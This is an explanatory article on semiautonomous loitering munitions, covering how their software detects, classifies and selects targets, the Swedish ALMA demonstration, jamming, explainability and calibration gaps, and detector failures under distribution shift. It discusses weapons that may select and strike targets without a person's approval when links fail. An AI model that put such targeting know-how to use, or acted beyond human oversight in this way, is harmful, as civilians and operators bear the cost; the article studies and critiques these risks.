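# Semiautonomous loitering munitions: unexplained target choices and overreliance on machine identification

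## What is a semiautonomous loitering munition, and what does its software decide?

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that circles over an area where soldiers expect to find a target, scans the ground with its sensors, and dives into a target and explodes when one appears. Engineers began developing the first ones in the 1980s. By 2023, manufacturers in up to 24 countries were producing them, according to a count cited in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), and the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine had made several models well known.

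A loitering munition searches for targets from the air, as a reusable armed drone can do for hours, but it destroys itself in the attack instead of releasing a weapon and flying home. A missile also destroys itself, but its crew normally fires it at a target that somebody has already found. A loitering munition may be launched before there is a target. Someone then has to find one, identify it and choose to hit it while the weapon is in the air, and software can now do a good part of that work.

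A semiautonomous weapon is one that, once activated, is meant to attack only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. This distinction is difficult to apply mainly because it depends on what counts as selecting a target.

### One attack, step by step

An attack runs through launch, search, detection, classification, selection, approval and final approach, with a chance to abort along the way. Designs differ in which of these steps a person performs.

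Before launching the weapon, a person sets the area it will search and, in the more automated designs, the types of object that count as targets. Software can fly the aircraft during the search, and an operator may or may not be watching the camera picture over a radio link.

Detection and classification are separate tasks, though people often confuse them. Detection means noticing an object in the picture, and classification means naming it, for example as a tank, lorry or radar vehicle. A person at a screen can do both, and so can onboard software. In machine target identification, software labels an object seen by a sensor as a target of a given kind. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software compares the camera's images with examples loaded beforehand and steers toward the target, without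 understanding the situation as an operator does. This simplifies how a trained model works, but the limit he describes is real. Such software can establish that an object looks more like a tank than like anything else on its list, but it does not compute whether anyone has a good reason to attack that tank.

The next step is to select one of the detected objects. An operator can do this by marking a vehicle on the screen, or software can do it by ranking the objects. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish software company Scaleout, describes how the company's drone system scores every object it has detected and passes the highest-scoring one to navigation. The scoring continues in flight, so a more valuable object that comes into view can replace the first without an operator's involvement. If a person had approved the first object, that approval would not cover the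 new one, so designers would need to lock the choice once it is approved to prevent such a switch.

Bode and Watts found that makers advertise most loitering munitions as having a "human in the loop", meaning that operators authorise strikes against targets the system has designated, monitor the weapon over a two-way data link, and can call off the attack if conditions change. By the time the operator is asked to approve a strike, software may already have found, identified and ranked the object, so the operator is judging the software's proposal.

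Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence. People show it when they follow wrong advice or miss something the machine did not flag. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports it as a common objection to software that recommends targets to commanders. An operator who reads a label off a screen is in much the same position as a commander using that software.

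Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a system produced a particular output. An operator who sees only a box labeled "tank" on the screen cannot tell why the software chose that label.

Software often controls the last part of the flight, even when a person did everything before that. This is called terminal guidance, and it usually begins after an operator has marked the target. The operator may still be able to abort, but only if the radio link works and they notice a problem in time.

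Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses two arrangements. In "man-in-the-loop", a person takes part directly in the critical decision. In "man-on-the-loop", the system carries out certain stages by itself while an operator monitors it and can step in. If the operator does nothing, for example because she is distracted or unsure, a strike that needs her approval does not happen, but one she is only supervising goes ahead.

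### Three designs

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, which some writers call the first loitering munition, to destroy air defence radars. Before launch, the crew gives it an area to search and a set of radio frequencies, but does not need to know where the radar is. The Harpy flies to the area and, if it detects a signal on one of those frequencies, homes in on the source and destroys it. No operator supervises that particular attack. The crew can program a later version, the Harpy NG, to attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen spot if it cannot find the target its operator designated.

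By the usual definitions, the Harpy is about as autonomous as a loitering munition gets, but its strikes are easy to explain. It strikes a place because something there was transmitting on a listed frequency. That may be a poor reason for a strike, since a radio signal carries no information about who is standing beside the antenna, but a person can state the rule, and anyone with a record of the signal can check it. So a weapon can be highly autonomous without being opaque. A weapon can also require human approval without showing why it selected a target. This makes oversight harder, because the human is then answerable for a judgement that nobody can inspect.

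In the second design, an operator flies the munition, or at least watches through its camera, then finds the target and marks it. Software then tracks the marked object and steers the munition into it. Wood and colleagues treat this "last mile targeting" separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, which is sensible because the software only has to match an object in the current image to the one the operator marked a moment ago. It does not have to identify what kind of object it is, such as a tank, but it can still make a wrong match and drift onto a neighbouring vehicle.

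Even in semiautonomous systems, the operator's share of the work can shrink. Auterion (2026), a company that makes drone software, announced in January that a single operator had commanded three strike drones at once at a US military range in Florida and destroyed three separate targets. The operator assigned the objectives, while software handled navigation, formation flying and terminal guidance, according to The Defense Post's *Auterion Tests One-to-Many Strike With Combat Drone Swarm*. A human still chose what to hit, but that person was dividing attention between three attacks, any of which might have needed an abort.

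The third design raises the problem of unexplained choices. Its makers train software on pictures of object classes, such as tanks, armoured vehicles and specialised transport, and the munition searches for these objects by itself. It may then show an operator what it has found, or it may pick a target itself. The software learns from examples what each class looks like, instead of using a written rule as simple as a list of frequencies. Saying that a target matched a learned pattern therefore explains much less than saying that it matched a listed frequency.

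A single weapon can fit more than one of these types. The Mini Harpy, for example, carries both a radar seeker and a camera. It can reportedly target sources of signals fully autonomously, but an operator uses the camera image to guide it to targets that don't emit any. Whether the Mini Harpy is autonomous therefore depends on which sensor the crew is using.

### What makers claim and what outsiders can check

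Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, tried to establish how widespread this automation is. They listed 24 systems that at least 16 states had acquired. Three of the systems target radars, eight target armour and thirteen are anti-personnel weapons.

Israel Aerospace Industries markets the Harpy as "fully autonomous", while the makers of most other systems emphasise the human in the loop. Presumably, buyers who expect jamming want a weapon that works without human help, while governments under criticism want one that a person controls. Bode and Watts found explicit references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 systems, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

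That is a count of public references, and it is three years old. The other 22 may have had such software without anyone publicising it, and the two may have had less than the references suggest. Watts and Bode had not used these weapons or observed their testing. They worked from brochures, press releases, media reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts, and they found the material on "autonomy" vague and sometimes contradictory. Their entry for the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese weapon that closely resembles the Harpy, is tentative as a result. The weapon can "possibly" operate without a human in the loop and "possibly" attack radar signals without direct supervision, and it "possibly" has some autopilot capability.

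Even when a weapon is known to have an autonomous mode, the army that owns it may forbid crews to use that mode, and outsiders seldom see the rules of engagement. Bode and Watts note that decades after the Harpy entered service, it was still unclear whether anyone had fielded weapons of its kind in an autonomous mode. Wood and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they had to rely on educated guesswork for some secret military systems. Most of what the public knows about the software's role in decisions to attack therefore comes from the companies that sell the software, and a claim that "a human approves every strike" deserves as much doubt as a claim of full autonomy.

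### Where semiautonomous ends and autonomous begins

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous and semiautonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy whose current definitions date from January 2023. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a supervisor can override it. A weapon is semiautonomous if its designers intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Software in a semiautonomous weapon may detect, track, identify and rank potential targets and steer the weapon on its final approach, provided the operator decides what to attack.

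In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person launches the weapon, it attacks when information from its sensors fits a general "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target, and does not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

The two definitions agree on a Harpy hunting radars and on a drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target. They can disagree over the phrase "specific target groups". An operator might draw a box on a map and order the munition to hit any armoured vehicle inside it. On a broad reading of the directive, the operator has selected a group, so the weapon is semiautonomous. On the Red Cross definition, it is autonomous because no person chose the vehicle it hits. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons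 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) saw a critical gap here because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The American terms may also change soon. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg report. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a version of the same report, says officials approved a revision of US targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine includes a forecast of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a human initiates them in current practice. That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical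 operational decisions, but this describes current practice and doesn't address the forecast.

However the term is defined, hardware alone does not determine whether a munition is semiautonomous. Scaleout built its drone software in separate parts so that users can run it at different levels of autonomy, depending on the mission, the aircraft and the rules of engagement. The reconnaissance part can run alone, with the drone reporting what it has found and returning, or it can pass a ranked target directly to the part that flies the attack. Both configurations use the same airframe and trained model, so an inspector who examined the drone on the ground would learn what it can do but would still have to ask how its user had configured it.

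### Jamming and the lost radio link

Someone chooses a weapon's configuration, but the weapon can also lose its human supervisor in flight if the enemy cuts the radio link. This is the main practical reason designers want the weapon itself to be able to identify targets.

A remotely operated munition depends on satellite navigation and on a radio link that carries the camera picture to the operator and commands back. In Ukraine, both sides jam these signals. If the link is lost, the operator can no longer see the target, mark it or call off the attack. If satellite navigation is lost, the drone may be unable to determine its position. Software that recognises objects and terrain needs neither signal, because it works from the camera picture on board. UNN's interviewees say that the operator first guides the drone to the target's area and that, if communication fails, an autonomous control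 system takes over and continues the assigned task, searching for and identifying the target without the operator.

Jamming cuts the link that an operator needs to approve or abort a strike. The munition's designers and users decide beforehand whether it will then give up, ditch or carry on. What the software decides can also depend on when the link drops. If the operator has already marked a vehicle, the software is carrying out a human choice. If the munition is still searching, it has only a general instruction, and the software selects the target of any strike that follows. A difference of a few seconds can therefore determine whether the same weapon, under the same jamming, makes a semiautonomous attack or an autonomous one.

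Not everyone in the industry wants to go that far. One specialist told UNN that he did not expect the operator to disappear in the short or medium term, because a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might develop an error and threaten friendly forces or civilians. Terekh said that the final decision should stay with a human. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. But another UNN interviewee said that software selects and recognises targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian drone units show. This is hard to verify, because footage of a drone hitting a lorry looks the same whether software chose the lorry or only tracked one that a person had marked.

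### The Swedish demonstration of January 2026

A test flight in Sweden gives a better-documented case of software doing the choosing. BAE Systems Bofors, an arms manufacturer, staged it under a programme for low-cost loitering munitions called Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA), with Scaleout supplying the software. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. (Strictly, a loitering munition crashes into its target. The programme uses the term anyway.)

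People drew the map, set the mission parameters and pressed the button to start the mission. The software then detected, classified and selected the target and flew the final approach without separate human approval. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection but did not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the whole mission took less than 320 seconds, about 200 of them spent on reconnaissance. If the software ranked the targets at the end of the reconnaissance, the pilot had around two minutes to review its choice and take over if needed.

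Scaleout's own summary, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, presents the flight as fully autonomous, with no need for a continuous radio link, but the link was up the whole time. The flight showed that the software could complete an attack without operator input. It did not show what the software does when the operator is out of reach and the scene contains something it has not encountered before. Tom's Hardware drew on an Ars Technica report and Scaleout's demonstration video, and BAE did not mention the strike in its release about the event. Neither TechRadar nor Tom's Hardware gives the number of attempts or any rate of wrong identifications. The demonstration had no official NATO procurement order behind it.

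It is still substantial evidence of capability, because one flight is enough to prove that a small drone can run the sequence from search to strike on its own. How to classify the flight is less clear. The drone was autonomous under the Red Cross definition, since no person chose the vehicle it hit. One could argue that it was semiautonomous under the US directive, because Tom's Hardware describes the mission as flying under human-set parameters to engage an armoured engineering vehicle, and an official could call that a target group that people had selected. The case for semiautonomous would be much stronger if the pilot had been required to confirm the software's first choice, with a ranked list to look at and a couple of minutes to decide whether the top entry was right. The software would have done the same work up to that point.

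## Why can operators not explain how the munition chose its target?

If the rules in Sweden had required the pilot to confirm the software's choice, the pilot could have seen that the armoured engineering vehicle was at the top of the list, and perhaps its score. But the list would not have shown what in the picture made the software classify it that way, and quite possibly nobody at Scaleout could have worked that out in two minutes, or at all.

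The explainability gap is the difference between what a person must know to judge an identification and what they can learn from the system. Part of the gap comes from how trained detectors work. The rest comes mostly from limits outside the model, such as how much information fits on a screen and which data survive the explosion.

### From picture to box, label and score

The software receives a camera picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. A trained detector multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then repeats the process on the sums, layer after layer. Early layers usually respond to edges and patches of texture, and later layers to larger shapes such as a hull or a wheel. For each object it finds, the detector produces the coordinates of a box around it, a label from a fixed list, and a score between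 0 and 1.

The score looks like a probability, so it helps to know where it comes from. In one common design, the network computes a raw total $z$ for every class on its list and converts the totals into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the score for class $k$. If the totals are 4 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for radar vehicle, the scores are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the screen shows "tank 0.84". A combine harvester is not on this list, but its scores must also add up to 1, so it may also get 0.84 for tank. Designers can add a class for "none of these", which helps if the training pictures for that class included things like combine harvesters.

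A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. Developers feed the network pictures that people have already labelled, and the program measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A finished detector typically has millions of weights, and the same weight can play a small part in recognising tanks, lorries and trees. No line in the file amounts to "if it has tracks and a turret, call it a tank". An engineer could print out all the weights and follow every multiplication for one picture, but this complete account of the arithmetic would not include a reason that anyone could agree or disagree with.

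A radar-homing weapon such as the Harpy follows an explicit rule, attacking whatever transmits on a listed frequency. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, notes that most autonomous weapons in use at the time worked from similarly clear parameters. The guns that defend ships against missiles, for example, mainly check an approaching object's speed and heading. A 2026 policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also contrasts newer systems with older air defence systems such as Patriot, which have caused tragic accidents but run on if-then code, so engineers could afterwards trace which input had led to which output.

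Philosophers disagree about what makes trained networks hard to understand. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity and traces each to just one of five common properties of these networks, which would mean at least three of the five do not cause opacity. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, name several causes. They call a system opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it given enough time, but it has too many weights to go through, or its developers retrain and replace it every few weeks, before anyone can finish reviewing it. They call it opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. They think this is often true of learned models, because training settles part of the program and people may not know which parts came from their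 instructions and which from patterns in the data.

The claim about principle is the less secure of the two, because someone may eventually be able to say what a given set of weights has learned, even though nobody can now. That possibility makes no difference to an operator with a few seconds to decide, but it could matter a great deal to an investigator who has a year.

### Five sources of the gap

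The reason people discuss most is that the model is unreadable. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff using an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone checks the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and takes no further action. The checker never learns why the software made the mistake and doesn't need to. This works as long as the human has a good view. An operator looking through haze at a vehicle a few dozen pixels wide may be unable to tell whether the label is right, and would then want to know what the software had based it on.

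A second source is the interface, which often leaves out results the software has computed. In the example above, the detector gave "lorry" a score of 0.11, but a display with room for one label and one number omits it. If the scores had been 0.50 for tank and 0.45 for ambulance, the operator would badly want to know about the ambulance, but the screen would show only "tank 0.50". In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) stresses that a remote operator's only contact with the machine is through the interface. She also warns that dashboards revealing part of the software's process add complexity, which can weaken human control. Showing the runner-up label seems a simple improvement, but showing twenty such details probably would not help.

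Even with a good display, an operator may lack the time or bandwidth to inspect anything further. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. The group campaigns for more human involvement, so its request for only five seconds suggests how fast these attacks happen. In that time an operator can notice that a "tank" is a bus, but can't go back through earlier frames or ask a colleague. Limited bandwidth can make this worse. The onboard software works from the full camera picture, but a jammed radio link may give the operator a blurred or frozen version, and so poorer evidence for checking the label than the software had when it assigned it.

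Secrecy keeps people from learning even what is known about the model. The software in the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculated that these frames would make 3.7 to 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and doubted that this was enough for a weapon. The comparison with film is a little unfair, because carefully chosen stills can show far more variety than hours of continuous footage. But outsiders cannot judge from the number alone whether the frames were enough. They would also need to know how many different vehicles the frames show, in what weather, and how many frames show things that only look like targets.

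The public record on the Turkish Kargu-2 is no better. Bode and Watts report that its maker, STM, has advertised "machine learning algorithms", but a buyer can't learn from that what data the algorithms were trained on. An army can demand more information from its supplier than the public gets, but the operator in the field may see none of it.

Finally, a loitering munition destroys itself in the attack, and any record that exists only on board is likely to be destroyed with it. If the link fails ten seconds before impact, the ground station has pictures up to that moment but not the last frames, the scores or any record of a switch to another object. A reusable drone would return with all of this. Wreckage sometimes yields evidence, as with the code recovered at Zaporizhzhia (discussed later with other real incidents), but an army that wants a dependable record has to transmit it before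 the explosion. Transmission is hardest under jamming, which is also designers' main reason for letting the software carry on alone.

Fixing one of these problems leaves the others in place. If a manufacturer published all its training data, people would still be unable to interpret the model. Even if they could interpret it fully, an investigator could not explain the target choice without the image the model had processed.

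### Explaining, predicting and knowing how often it is right

Understanding the system can mean at least three things: being able to explain a single decision, to predict how the system will behave in general, or to say how reliable it is, meaning how often it is right under stated conditions. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, treats explainability, predictability and reliability as separate dimensions, and people can have one kind of understanding without the others.

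Reliability, predictability and explainability are different properties. If a detector is right nine times out of ten in tests, its reliability is known, but nobody may be able to say which of its labels will be wrong. Another detector might label a certain model of combine harvester as a tank every time. It is unreliable around farms, yet anyone who knows about this error can predict it and keep the weapon away from the harvesters during the harvest. An explanation doesn't guarantee reliability. An engineer might discover that the software labeled a vehicle as a tank because of the tracks on the ground behind it, which would explain the label and also show that it had a poor basis.

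*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study by Holland Michel (2020), put two requirements at the centre of the debate about military AI. A system should do what people expect, and it should do so for reasons they can understand. Bode and Watts quote his definition of predictability as the "extent to which a system's outputs or effects can be anticipated". They report that, in his account, the black box problem arises when an operator can see what a system did but cannot understand why it did that rather than something else.

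Holland Michel also explains why even a system that passed its tests is difficult to predict. The difficulty depends on how complex the task and surroundings are and how many systems are interacting. An operator has to anticipate both what the munition will encounter and how it will respond, and a learned system may respond in ways that no person would find reasonable. If the system keeps adjusting itself during a mission, it may also develop untested behaviour.

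Wood argues that users of a weapon need prediction much more than explanation. Soldiers learn in training when a weapon works and when it doesn't, and that is enough to use it lawfully and safely. They don't also need to be able to design or repair it. In his view, explanations mainly help the people who build a system and those who have to find out why it went wrong. He adds that an explainable system might look safer than it is, which could make its users less careful.

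Wood's argument is convincing for a weapon that follows a list of frequencies, because a crew can use the list to predict what the weapon will do somewhere new. With a trained detector, the crew has to predict from test results, which apply only to conditions like those of the test. (The next section covers how detectors fail when conditions differ, a problem called distribution shift.) To judge whether the results will hold in a new place, it would help to know what the software relies on. Snow may matter little if the software relies on the shape of the hull, but it matters a lot if the software relies on the contrast between a vehicle and green fields. So predicting what a learned system will do often requires some of the explanation that Wood thinks users can do without. Wood and Rebera nearly concede this when they write that users of an opaque system may not know what mistakes could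 occur, or why, and so cannot set limits to guard against them.

Bode and Watts go further and want states to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because it may fundamentally change people's ability to predict, explain and account for an attack.

### What a score of 0.9 should mean

If operators cannot learn why the software chose a label, they could at least use a trustworthy confidence score to judge how much to rely on it. The score would need to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right.

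Suppose a munition's software makes 100 detections and gives each a score of 0.9. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 of the detections should be correct. If only 70 are correct, the displayed scores overstate the software's reliability by 20 percentage points, and an operator who relied on them to approve all 100 would make 30 mistakes instead of the expected 10.

The formula for the score does not ensure that it matches how often the software is right. It compares the classes on the list with one another and does not use the software's past accuracy. Engineers can check the scores against labelled test pictures and rescale them until they match the share of correct identifications. The correction then holds for conditions like those in the test pictures. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a targeting model trained for one environment will give confident but wrong outputs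 in another, and that neither the operator nor the system can flag this in real time. The warning describes a loss of calibration, but the group gives no measured figures.

A detector's confidence scores can be calibrated and still be nearly useless to the operator. If 90 per cent of its labels are correct and it gives every label a score of 0.9, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but the operator cannot use them to tell correct labels from wrong ones. To be helpful, the detector must also give lower scores to labels that are more likely to be wrong.

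Operators are unlikely to discover bad calibration by themselves. A crew might approve ten strikes, each scored 0.9, and later learn that three of the targets were wrong. Even with perfect calibration, three or more errors in ten would occur about 7 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent, so the crew could reasonably blame bad luck. Thirty errors in 100 strikes would be too many to explain that way. But a crew may never learn whether a target was correctly labelled, particularly if the only footage came from the munition's own camera. Testers therefore have to measure calibration before the weapon reaches its users.

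### Who needs to know what

An operator who has only a few seconds to decide needs to know of any reason to doubt this particular identification. A clear picture, a calibrated confidence score and the second most likely label would probably help more with this than a full account of the model's reasoning, even if one existed. The operator also needs training on the kinds of mistakes the software tends to make.

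Wood and Rebera compare such training to getting to know a new colleague, and Wood's earlier article compares the operator to the handler of a working animal. The handler cannot explain the animal's mind but learns the signs that it is unsure. The comparison only partly fits loitering munitions, because a handler may work with the same dog for years, whereas each munition flies once. The operator therefore has to get to know the model through simulators and other munitions of the same type. Wood and Rebera themselves say developers may retrain such models within weeks or months, and after an update, a feel for the old version could mislead the operator.

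When commanders decide whether to launch, it is useful to know how the weapon will behave in that area and during those hours, and how often it will be wrong. Wood and Rebera hold that, other things being equal, commanders should by default not deploy an opaque system. Those who don't know what mistakes it might make, or how serious they could be, should not use it. Those with some understanding should set tight limits on area and time. More senior commanders may have only a general idea of the system, so someone who knows both the system and the team should decide on each launch.

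They allow an exception for a commander who would otherwise run out of judgement, which they treat as a finite resource that fatigue and overload use up. They picture a meter running from 100 to 0, and argue that someone who delegated tasks to an opaque system should finish the day close to 0, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. This makes sense as a check on lazy delegation, but it also means that opaque weapons would be in the air when the person responsible for them had the least judgement left to supervise them.

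Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states party to the protocol to review new weapons before adopting them. The lawyers and engineers who carry out these reviews mostly need a weapon to be reliable, as measured across all the conditions in which the army intends to use it, and they need access to the training data and test results to establish this. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the campaign group Article 36, named after that article, goes further and proposes making explicability a legal requirement, which would rule out some kinds of system entirely.

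How far commanders can trust a weapon depends on what its reviewers were willing to accept. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* describes the traditional view, on which an army doesn't acquire unlawful weapons, so commanders can trust what they are issued. The article predicts that states will treat the trustworthiness of AI as a matter of degree. A weapon could then pass review with known weaknesses, and the commander would have to be told what they are. Holland Michel's study examines what level of predictability and understandability is appropriate for a given use. UNIDIR complained in *Mystery Machines*, its announcement of the study, that it was still unclear how anyone would measure or enforce such thresholds.

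An accident investigator is the one person who needs an explanation of a single decision. The investigator can't learn from the software's one-in-ten error rate why the munition hit a particular bus, or whether it will hit the next one. That requires the pictures from the flight and an exact copy of the model that was running. With both, the investigator can run the same pictures through the model again, changing one thing at a time to see when the label changes. (A later section discusses whether explanations produced this way can be trusted.) Without the pictures, the investigator can only test the model on similar scenes and guess.

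### Human judgement is opaque too

Expecting an explanation for a munition's choices may hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Kovite (2019), a lawyer with the American Red Cross and an officer in the US Army Reserve, makes this objection in *I, Black Box*. She argues that people have surprisingly little insight into their own decisions and invent reasons afterwards without noticing.

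In one experiment she cites, people memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but when explaining their choice they mentioned the box or their mother's shopping, never the word pair. In another, people chose which of two photographed women they found more attractive, and the experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures. They noticed only a quarter of the swaps. Those who missed a swap readily explained why they preferred the woman they had rejected, one of them citing her earrings.

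Kovite finds the same thing in war. In 2011, US soldiers in Afghanistan who had been attacked every day for a week saw what they took to be armed men building a fighting position, and their commander called in an air strike. The strike hit girls who were cutting grass with sickles. In 2015, before US forces struck a hospital in Kunduz and killed about 40 civilians, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Someone on the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. This restated the assumption the crew member had questioned. Kovite concludes that software that shows how it reached a decision could be easier to correct than a person.

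Her evidence shows that an operator's account of a decision may be sincere and still be false, but not that human reasons are worthless. She acknowledges that people correctly linked a cause to their choice when they had noticed it and found it plausible that it would influence them. "I saw a long barrel" is a reason of that kind, and others can check it against the video. An operator who must pick out a vehicle is more likely to know the reason for the choice than someone naming a detergent.

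The usual reply to Kovite is that people can be questioned and held to account. An investigator can confront an operator with the radio log, ask what would have changed the decision, and notice when the answers are inconsistent. The operator can admit the mistake, learn from it or face punishment. The Kunduz case supports this reply better than it supports Kovite's argument. She can point out what was wrong with the answer the crew member got from the ground because both the question and the answer were in plain words. She thinks a machine would be unlikely to use such circular reasoning. But an ordinary detector, run again on the same picture, normally produces the same label and score, which is no more of a reassessment than the crew member got. Her hope depends on software that can give its real reasons, and she acknowledges that this depends on research succeeding.

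Punishing an operator does not reveal what the operator was thinking, but it gives the operator a motive to be careful and gives the victims someone who must answer them. Wood and Rebera argue that machines can take over tasks but never responsibility, which people can redistribute among themselves but not get rid of.

A semiautonomous munition complicates the comparison because it combines a human judgement with a machine's. An investigator can ask the operator why she approved the strike, and she may truthfully reply that the screen showed "tank 0.93" and the picture was too poor for her to check the label. Her superiors can then decide whether she was right to rely on it, but she cannot tell them why the software produced it.

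## How does machine target identification go wrong?

A detector can miss an object, in which case the operator sees no box around it, or it can mislabel one. A mislabeled object still gets the usual box, label and score, so the display can mark a combine harvester "tank 0.93" just as it would a real tank.

The consequences of a false identification depend on the weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares autonomous weapons with decision-support systems, which are software that recommends targets or actions to people but does not itself apply force. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, whereas one by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. A semiautonomous munition is usually like a decision-support system in this respect, because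 an operator has to approve the strike. That changes if the munition loses its link to the operator during the search and its users have configured it to continue without the link.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the conditions in which people use it. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) list lighting, camera angle, resolution, road layout and the local mix of vehicles among the causes. Detectors they adapted to new regions with artificially generated images scored 4 to 23 per cent higher than detectors trained only on the original region, which gives a rough idea of how much the shift had reduced performance.

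These tests usually score detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 per cent. AP rises when a detector finds more of the objects in the test pictures and falls when it draws boxes where there are no objects. It covers the full range of confidence thresholds. A box often counts as correct if the area it shares with the hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A detector that found every object and raised no false alarms would score 100 per cent. An AP of 30 per cent is far below that, though it does not mean that 30 per cent of the labels are right.

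In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested freely available detectors on military scenes. The team, from European research institutes and defence companies, had new footage of tanks, other armoured vehicles, cars and people that no outside developer could have used for training. On aerial images, the best detector reached an average precision of 18.7 per cent. Extra training on VisDrone, a collection of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs, raised the best result to 27.1 per cent. For small objects in aerial images, up to about 32 by 32 pixels, no detector scored above 10 per cent on a stricter version of this measure.

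A weapons maker could probably do much better, because it would train on military pictures. The detectors also lost marks for harmless reasons, such as leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box marking the tank, and all the aerial pictures came from a single site in France. But the team concluded that developers still need pictures of military scenes, and these are scarce. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, reports that large, representative collections of military pictures are often too expensive or impossible to acquire. A weapon trained on a small collection is more likely to meet conditions that the collection didn't cover.

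Changes in weather and light can cause machines to misidentify targets. *LiG-DETR* (2026) presents a detector for aerial pictures and tests it in sun, dusk, fog, night and rain that were missing from its training data. Its average precision was 29.1 per cent, five points more than that of RF-DETR-L, an existing detector. The average was 57.1 per cent for large objects and 16.5 per cent for small ones. Part of the shortfall is due to object size, because small objects in drone pictures are hard to find in any weather. Developers could collect pictures in every season, but *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on drone-spotting software, describes this as costly and difficult to control, especially in bad weather. Some researchers simulate the weather instead. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025), for example, offers artificial aerial pictures in six weather conditions.

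Detectors also do worse on some types of terrain. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on each of three collections of aerial photographs and tested all nine on computer-generated scenes. Urban scenes were a weak point for all nine and industrial scenes for seven. "Weak" meant more than one percentage point below the detector's overall score. Overall scores were between 81 and 94 per cent, so a weak score could still be high. Adding a few thousand real pictures of the weak scene types to the training data raised the overall score by up to 13 points. In a separate test, adding the same number of unrelated pictures made two of the three detectors worse on most scene types, so simply collecting more data may not fix the problem.

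A larger failure reportedly occurred in Project Maven, a US military programme that uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven was trained on pictures from the American war in Afghanistan and was of little use for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia invaded. The US had to collect satellite pictures of Ukraine and add them to the training data. The group cites a podcast for this account and gives no error rates.

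The angle of view can affect identification as much as the place. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested networks on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The networks identified 83 to 89 per cent of vehicles at the angles in their training data, but 57 per cent when the angle differed by 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Results may differ for camera images, but a munition's view of its target also changes steadily as it dives.

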